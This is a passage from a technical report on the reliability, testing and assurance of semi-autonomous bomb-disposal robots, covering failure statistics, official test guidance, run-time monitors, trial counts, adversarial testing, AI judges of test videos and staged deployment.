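
There seems to be no public figure for the mean time between failures of the T4, the T7 or the US Army's current medium-sized disposal robot. *Fort Hood Soldiers Put Army's Latest Robot to the Test*, published by Mobility Engineering Technology, reports that disposal soldiers tested the Army robot at Fort Hood. PNNL (2026), a US government laboratory, helped first responders assess three ground robots over four days, which is too short to measure how often a robot breaks down. Kirichenko gives only a hint of reliability in Ukraine, describing an armed robot that held a position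 for 45 days with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Regular servicing may have prevented breakdowns, so the 45 days do not count as failure-free running time.

### The chance of finishing a two-hour task

If a robot is equally likely to fail in every minute, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 8 hours means a 1 in 480 chance of failure per minute. Its chance of completing a 120-minute task without failing is (479/480)¹²⁰, or 78%. For a task of length t, the chance is exp(−t/MTBF).

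| Source | MTBF | Chance of finishing two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, low end of ten studies | 6 hours | 72% |
| Carlson and Murphy, 13 robots | 8 hours | 78% |
| Carlson and Murphy, high end of ten studies | 20 hours | 90% |
| Carlson and colleagues, 15 robots | 24 hours | 92% |
| DOT&E, SUGV in 2010 | 178 hours | 99% |

The studies did not all count failures the same way, and assuming a constant failure rate is often inaccurate. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson found that the time between failures varied so widely that they warn against using their averages to predict future failures. Suppose half the intervals between failures average 1 hour, perhaps because a repair did not hold, and the other half average 15 hours. The overall MTBF is still 8 hours, but a newly repaired robot has only a 51% chance of finishing the two-hour task.

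Wear, heat and hard use also change the failure rate. The tunnel robot's weight tore its tracks, which were designed for a lighter machine, and some of its circuits failed after long periods in direct sunlight and recovered only after the robot had cooled for about half an hour. Its batteries lasted two to three hours, so a flat battery was unlikely in the first hour and almost certain by the fourth. The estimated failure rate for a disposal robot climbing several flights of stairs on a hot day should therefore be higher than its average.

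### Faults that mislead the software

A broken part can do more harm if the robot keeps working than if it stops. Suppose a robot has tracks half a metre apart and estimates its position by counting their turns. If one track slips by 2% over 5 metres, it covers 10 cm less ground than the other. The robot turns by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 radians, or about 11°, and ends up roughly half a metre to one side, while its estimate shows a straight line. An operator driving by video would probably correct the drift without thinking about it, but software that relies on the track count alone would not detect it.

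A bent camera mount shifts the apparent position of every target, like the misaligned camera described earlier, and taking more pictures of the target with the same camera will not reveal the error. The robot could check for this before each approach by looking at a mark on its own body, which will appear in the wrong place if the mount has moved.

A force sensor stuck at zero is especially dangerous because the arm could keep pushing harder without the measured force ever reaching the programmed limit. Pressing the gripper gently against the robot's own frame before the approach would reveal the fault. This check takes seconds, but a part can still fail afterward, so the robot should also stop whenever two sensors disagree by more than a set amount.

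### Accidents and stranded robots

Little has been published about robot failures during real disposal work. The work destroyed many Wheelbarrows in Northern Ireland and left many robots in Iraq needing repair, but those totals do not separate explosions from breakdowns or lost links. There seems to be no reliable public account of a lost link or an autonomous movement setting off a device. That is weak evidence of safety, since few disposal robots act autonomously and armies have good reasons to keep their failures secret.

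Retrieving a stranded robot can put a person in danger. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* describes a case from the war in Ukraine, though not from disposal work. A damaged robot near the front could no longer move, so a soldier entered the danger zone with a recovery vehicle, loaded the robot aboard and returned safely. A disposal team whose robot breaks down beside a bomb must also decide whether to send someone to fetch it, and may do better to leave it there and send a second robot.

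## Testing the system before it is trusted

No design prevents every breakdown, lost link or bad plan, so an assessor, perhaps from an army's procurement branch or a police force, has to judge whether a robot fails rarely and harmlessly enough to use near a bomb. The assessor can start by writing down the operating conditions and listing the hazards of each action the robot may choose, then test the parts, test the whole system with real operators, limit the first use, and test again after every change.

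Much of a teleoperated robot's safety depends on the operator's judgement, which the team already checks during training. When the robot chooses its own actions, more of the responsibility falls on the people who design, build and test it, as the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out.

### Official guidance in the US and the UK

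The guidebook covers the tests that engineers run during development. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), deals with systems that contain AI. The department's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests, in which typical users try the system in realistic conditions. Pentagon manuals set out requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

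Both main documents have gaps that matter for disposal robots. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), because test procedures for them are not yet mature. That probably excludes planners based on language models and many vision-language-action models. The autonomy guidebook excludes automated tasks on human-operated systems and decision aids that do not physically act. It might therefore not cover "click and grasp" on an otherwise teleoperated robot, or software that only flags munitions on a screen. Neither document binds civilian police, though a police force could use the methods.

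Britain's Ministry of Defence sets out its main rules on dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024. The ministry's safety standard for contractors, Defence Standard 00-056, centres on a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Neither document is specific to bomb disposal.

### Writing down the operating conditions

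The assessor starts with the operating environment, which a safety case must state. "Suitable for indoor use" is too vague to test. A better statement might specify dry and level floors, light above 50 lux, bags 20 to 60 cm wide, video delay under half a second, and no self-closing doors.

Even a short list of test conditions produces many combinations. Five kinds of floor, four light levels, six kinds of bag, three levels of radio quality and four kinds of door make 1,440 combinations (5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 4). For military systems in general, the Department of Defense puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios in the billions or trillions.

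With combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's manual, testers don't have to try all 1,440 combinations. They can choose runs so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once, which takes at least 6 × 5 = 30 runs and usually not many more. These runs will expose a fault that occurs only when a shiny floor and dim light are combined, but they may miss one that also requires a particular bag.

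The statement should also specify who notices when conditions change. The robot can measure light, tilt and radio delay, but the operator has to judge whether someone has laid a carpet over a wire. Breakdown rates also depend on conditions, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extends the usual mean time to failure to allow for this.

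### Listing the hazards of each action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards, including those that can arise when no part breaks. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table illustrates with a robot opening a door.

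| How the action goes wrong | Opening a door |
|---|---|
| The robot does not act when it should | It does not stop when the door resists. |
| It acts when it should not | It pulls a door that no specialist has approved. |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It pulls before the latch is free, and the door jerks. |
| It acts for too long or too short a time | It lets go early, and the spring slams the door. |

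In every row, the motors and sensors could be working perfectly.

The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case in which experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between person and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person may have been unsafe.

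Nobody can tell how many of the 50 would have caused an accident, and the method gives no probabilities. Its results also depend on who takes part, so a disposal team should include its own technicians alongside the software engineers.

### What the standard robot tests measure

The US standards agency NIST has spent years developing tests for response robots with the standards body ASTM. NIST's *Response Robots* (2010) describes tests for remotely operated vehicles, covering mobility, manipulation, sensors, battery life, radio, operator interfaces, logistics and safety. At one event that year, 30 emergency responders, including bomb technicians, were due to try robots on stairs, steps, slopes and mazes at Disaster City, a training centre in Texas. The robots included PackBots, TALONs and Andros models, so the results apply directly to bomb-disposal hardware.

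Each test uses the same apparatus for every robot, and operators repeat the task often enough to give statistically meaningful results. Buyers can then compare models, and technicians can measure their own skill. But a good score reflects both the robot and its driver. If the robot makes the choices, the assessor needs to ask further questions.

| Standard test | With a teleoperated robot | What to add when the robot chooses |
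|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Can the operator pick up the object? | Does the robot pick the right one of two similar objects, and stop if neither matches? |
| Maze | Can the operator find the way through on video? | Does the robot stay out of forbidden areas and report a blocked route? |
| Stairs | Can the robot climb them? | Does it recognise stairs it should not attempt? |
| Radio out of sight | Where does control fail? | What does the robot do next if it is holding or touching something? |

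NIST's tests extend somewhat beyond teleoperation. Two of its mazes test mapping software, and NIST designed one with few features for the software to recognise.

NIST wants developers to practise on its test equipment, which makes sense when a person is learning to drive the robot. But software can become very good at one set of blocks and shelves without improving anywhere else, so an autonomous robot also needs tests its developers have never seen.

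### Testing the parts

Engineers can test one piece of software thousands of times in the time a full robot trial would take. Katz, Zizyte and colleagues demonstrated this on a Husky, a small self-driving rover, in *Robustness Inside Out Testing*. They fed unexpected values into its navigation module until it crashed, then found that it crashed when the product of two numbers in a map update was negative or very large.

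They then worked backwards to find out whether anything outside the robot could produce those numbers, and found that destinations in one strip along the bottom of the map could. These destinations were valid, so a test that tried only strange inputs would have missed them. The researchers estimated that random testing would take about 60,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of hitting the strip. That is a chance of roughly 1 in 26,000 per attempt, so 299 random drives would have had about a 1% chance of finding the fault.

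The researchers had altered the rover's software to use a message it normally ignores, and the original version could not have crashed this way. The example still shows why the modules need testing even after a long run of successful drives.

A recogniser needs a different kind of test, using data its developers never receive. The Department of Defense's manual requires this independent test set, which must include examples unlike those used in training. For a disposal robot, people outside the company would supply photographs of bags and devices.

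The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with performance in use. For example, software that recognises 99% of bags in sharp photographs may do much worse on a moving robot with a dirty lens.

### What formal proof can show

For some parts of the system, engineers can improve on testing with formal proof, which shows mathematically that a design always has a stated property. One type, model checking, checks every state that a simplified model of the system can reach.

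Suppose the software that controls firing has five modes and four yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the operator has given the command. It has at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 states, so a computer can check them all and find any sequence of events that leads to firing without a human command. A computer can't check the camera software this way, because even a small grey picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ possible values.

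| Claim | Can engineers prove it? | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The software never commands a gripper speed above 1 cm/s | Yes | Every command passes through the speed limiter. |
| The disruptor cannot fire without a human command | Yes, for the control software | The electronics match the model, and only the operator can send the command. |
| The gripper stays a metre from the object marked as the bag | Yes, within limits | Position errors stay below a stated size. |
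| The object marked as the bag is the bag | No | |

The last claim is about the world outside the software, so a proof would not prevent the earlier mix-up in which the robot avoids the laptop bag and backs into the rucksack. Likewise, a human command before every shot does not mean the human chose the right target.

Even claims that can be proved need hardware tests. A limiter can cap the commanded speed, but a gripper may still move faster if the robot slides on a ramp or a motor controller fails. The Department of Defense also cautions that proof can require too much computing for very large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world. Proof makes most sense for small, critical pieces such as the firing control and the speed limiter.

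### Monitors that stop the robot

A run-time monitor is a small program, separate from the planner, that checks the robot's speed, force and position against set limits during operation. If the robot crosses a limit, the monitor stops it or switches it to a simpler, safer mode. The monitor does not depend on how the planner works, so engineers can use one even when the planner is a neural network that nobody can prove correct.

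The monitor, like a preview, can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same position estimate, so it needs its own range finder or contact sensor. It should also run on its own processor so that one frozen computer can't disable both.

Setting the limits is hard too. A force of 5 newtons may be fine on a door handle but too much on a bag, and a safe speed depends on distance, slope and what the gripper is holding. The Department of Defense says that defining such limits and checking them in real time is a significant challenge.

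Limits that are too tight cause false stops. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 72,000 checks in a two-hour task. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false stop is about 51%. Requiring two bad readings in a row would nearly eliminate random false alarms, but a gripper moving at 5 cm/s would travel another 5 mm before the monitor reacted. Operators who see too many false stops may switch the monitor off.

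Testers need to trigger the monitor on purpose at different points in the task, because a stop in an empty corridor is little evidence of how the robot will behave when stopped halfway through lifting an object.

### How many trials are enough

Testing the whole robot takes much longer, so the assessor needs to know how many trials are needed to support a claim. Suppose a manufacturer claims at least 99% success. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure. At 299 trials, that chance drops just below 5%. If the robot succeeds in all 299, the assessor can claim at least 99% success with 95% confidence, meaning a robot below that standard would pass less than one time in twenty.

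One failure changes the calculation. The assessor now needs the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This first falls below 5% at 473 trials.

| Success rate to claim, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If each trial takes 20 minutes, including putting the room back in order, 299 trials take about 100 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000.

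Good robots can also fail the test. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Extending the test to 473 trials after a single failure gives the robot a second chance to pass, so a robot with a true success rate of exactly 99% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The assessor should therefore choose the number of trials and permitted failures beforehand. If engineers fix the software after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier successes belong to a different version.

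These figures apply only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. If 284 of the 299 runs are in good light and 15 are in the dark, the dark runs support a claim of only 82% success in the dark. Repeating the same room and bag 299 times gives little evidence about other rooms and bags.

### Why a bomb-maker breaks the statistics

The calculation assumes that the trials and future call-outs are random samples from the same set of situations. That is reasonable for differences in door handles and lighting, but an IED-maker can choose the situation the robot handles worst.

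Suppose the robot fails only with one unusual kind of bag, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test objects. The robot succeeds 99.9% of the time and has a 74% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If a bomb-maker learns of the weakness and always uses that bag, the robot will fail on every one of that person's devices. More trials with the same mixture of bags would only make the 99.9% figure more precise.

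The assessor therefore needs a second kind of test, in which people try to make the robot fail and learn from each attempt. The Department of Defense recommends such adversarial testing, but notes that assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. A useful report would list what the testers tried, how much they knew about the software, how long they took to find each weakness and whether the fix withstood another attempt. Reducing these results to a success rate makes little sense. The team would have good reason to keep the report secret.

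No amount of adversarial testing shows that the robot is safe against every disguise, so its recogniser should still never declare an object safe.

### Simulators and inert replicas

Simulation allows far more test runs than a real robot can complete. The Department of Defense describes simulators that run faster than real time and can cover trillions of scenarios. Simulators are well suited to finding planning errors, such as entering the wrong room, and to testing dangerous events, such as losing the communications link on a staircase.

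Simulators are less reliable when the gripper touches cloth, zips or loose wires, whose movement is difficult to model. A simulated failure is still often useful because an engineer can try to reproduce it on the real robot, but a simulated success is weaker evidence because the simulator may have left out whatever would have gone wrong. Simulated runs should not count towards the 299 unless the testers have shown that the simulator predicts real results for that task.

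The Department of Defense suggests testing software on simulated vehicles, then on small, inexpensive ones, before trying it on the final system. A disposal team could test navigation software on a small robot before installing it on a 300 kg T7, but would have to repeat every test involving contact on the T7, because its larger arm has different weight, stiffness and strength.

For tests in which the robot touches the device, the team can use an inert replica, which contains no explosive. Sensors inside it could record tilting, shocks and force, including bumps that do not show on video. The assessor could then fail a run in which the robot finished the task but pushed the replica too hard. These tests cannot show whether a real device would tolerate, for example, a 5-newton push, so specialists have to set the force limit cautiously.

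### Letting software judge the test runs

Someone has to judge whether each run succeeded, which is slow when there are thousands of videos. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that interpret images could do this instead. It had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of which showed successful runs.

The researchers report precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that the model passed. Because there were as many failed runs as successful ones, the share of failed runs that each model passed is recall × (1 ÷ precision − 1).

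| Task | GPT: good runs passed | GPT: failed runs passed | Gemini: good runs passed | Gemini: failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 25% | 5% | 73% | 57% |
| Pick up an object | 54% | 16% | 84% | 54% |
| Put an object in a container | 74% | 2% | 65% | 18% |
| Put one object on another | 75% | 3% | 87% | 42% |

When deciding whether to accept a robot, passing a failed run is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one. Suppose a robot fails three of 299 pick-up trials. If each model's errors were independent, Gemini would have about a 15% chance of passing all three failures, which would make the robot look flawless. GPT would have less than a 1% chance of doing so, but it would also reject about 136 of the 296 good runs, which people would then have to review.

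The models sometimes passed a run in which the arm had moved the wrong drink can, an error similar to a bomb-disposal robot inspecting the wrong bag. When asked to rate quality, they often missed slight collisions, unsteady grips and brief losses of control, any of which could matter beside a bomb. Both models were highly confident when they were wrong, so the assessor could not catch these errors by reviewing only the doubtful cases. Four open models did worse in a pilot test, where they passed every video.

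GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025. Newer models may judge better, but the assessor would have to measure their errors too. The study used no real robots, and video from real robots can be blurred or poorly lit.

Each automated verdict cost about three cents and took seven seconds. That is attractive for thousands of runs, but Saurabh and colleagues say people are generally faster and more reliable with a small set. People should watch all 299 acceptance trials, with sensors in the replica as a check. Software could sort larger batches for them, provided they also review a random sample of the runs it passes.

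### Planting errors in front of real operators

A robot that fails less often can still be less safe to operate if its failures are harder to notice. Suppose robot A fails on 5% of tasks, but its failures are obvious and the operator stops 80% of them in time, so harm is possible on 1% of tasks. Robot B fails on only 3% of tasks, but its failures are hard to see and the operator stops 30% of them, so harm is possible on 2.1%. Tests of the robots without operators would favour B.

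The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome. The robot would take too long to make enough mistakes by itself, so testers should introduce some deliberately. The MIT experiment on previewed plans did not do this.

The guidebook describes a test interface that lets testers alter sensor readings, introduce software faults and override controls. In a bomb-disposal trial, they might move the marker from one bag to another, show an old scan as if it were new, or make the robot report a photograph it never took. They would record whether the operator noticed, how long it took and whether the response helped. They should also count how often operators stopped a robot that was working correctly.

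If 20 operators each face five planted errors and catch 80 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The range is wider if some operators are much better than others.

If testers plant an error in one of every four runs, they need only 400 runs to test 100 errors, but operators will soon expect errors and watch more closely than they would on a real call-out. Planting an error in one of every 50 runs is more realistic but requires 5,000 runs. A practical compromise would be to test most operators with frequent errors and a smaller group with rare ones, then estimate how much attention drops when errors are rare.

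The operators should be working technicians rather than the manufacturer's demonstrators, and some should be near the end of a long shift. They should do the same tasks with supervised autonomy and by teleoperation, in a varied order. Evaluators should compare how often each method disturbs the replica device, how long it takes, and how often someone would have had to approach the device on foot.

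### Limiting the first use

Even a thorough acceptance test will miss some rare failures. The Department of Defense says that complete testing before deployment is often impossible for autonomous systems and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It expects testing to continue after acceptance, with monitoring, realistic exercises and further attempts to make the system fail.

A cautious team might first let the robot drive itself back along a route it has just covered, with an empty gripper and an operator watching. After enough successful trips, the team could add driving to a marked point in a searched room. Opening doors would come later, and only with a specialist's approval. Each extension needs its own evidence, since a thousand safe return trips provide almost no evidence about whether the robot can grasp a handle.

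Experience builds up slowly. The British Army regiment described earlier handles 2,500 to 3,000 tasks a year. If a robot drove itself back on one task in ten, the regiment would need about a year to record 299 such trips.

The team should agree beforehand on which events would end the permission, such as any unplanned contact with a suspicious object. It also needs a quick way to return to the previous arrangement. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers should support the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode when problems appear. On a disposal robot, the safer mode would usually be teleoperation.

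### Testing again after every change

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires testers to check again that critical safety features work if a system is changed after its first operational tests. They must also look for new operating states, meaning conditions the system could not previously be in. The directive may not cover disposal robots, but the Department of Defense recommends applying its principles to all military autonomous systems.

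Not every change requires repeating every test.

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Stair-climbing, radio range and proofs about firing control | Recognition, missions that depend on it and planted errors |
| New gripper | Recognition and radio range | Calibration, force limits and all contact tasks |
| New planning software | Recognition and hardware | Whole missions, monitors and planted errors |
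| New type of site | Proofs about the software | Sensors, radio and trials at such sites |

Retraining can make a recogniser worse at detecting objects it could already recognise, because the model uses many of the same internal numbers for every object. The detection rate measured before retraining may therefore no longer apply. Operators may also have learned when to distrust the old version, and that experience could mislead them with the new one.

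A retrained system can do better on average and still fail in new ways. Suppose the old version finds 950 of 1,000 munitions in a test set and the retrained version finds 960. The retrained version may have found 35 that the old one missed, but missed 25 that the old one found. The assessor should look at those 25 individually, because they could all be the same type of munition.

The directive requires tests to confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. The British Army retrained its recogniser in this way in Project GARA. The more often a team retrains the software, the less time it has to repeat the other tests. Automatic tests can run overnight on stored images and simulated missions, but trials with operators take days. Until the trials are finished, the team could use the new version only to flag additional objects for a specialist and keep the old version for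 everything else.

The hidden test images also become less reliable once developers learn which ones the recogniser got wrong. The developers can train it to get those right, and its next score will then overstate how well it recognises new images. The assessor has to keep adding images that the developers have not seen.
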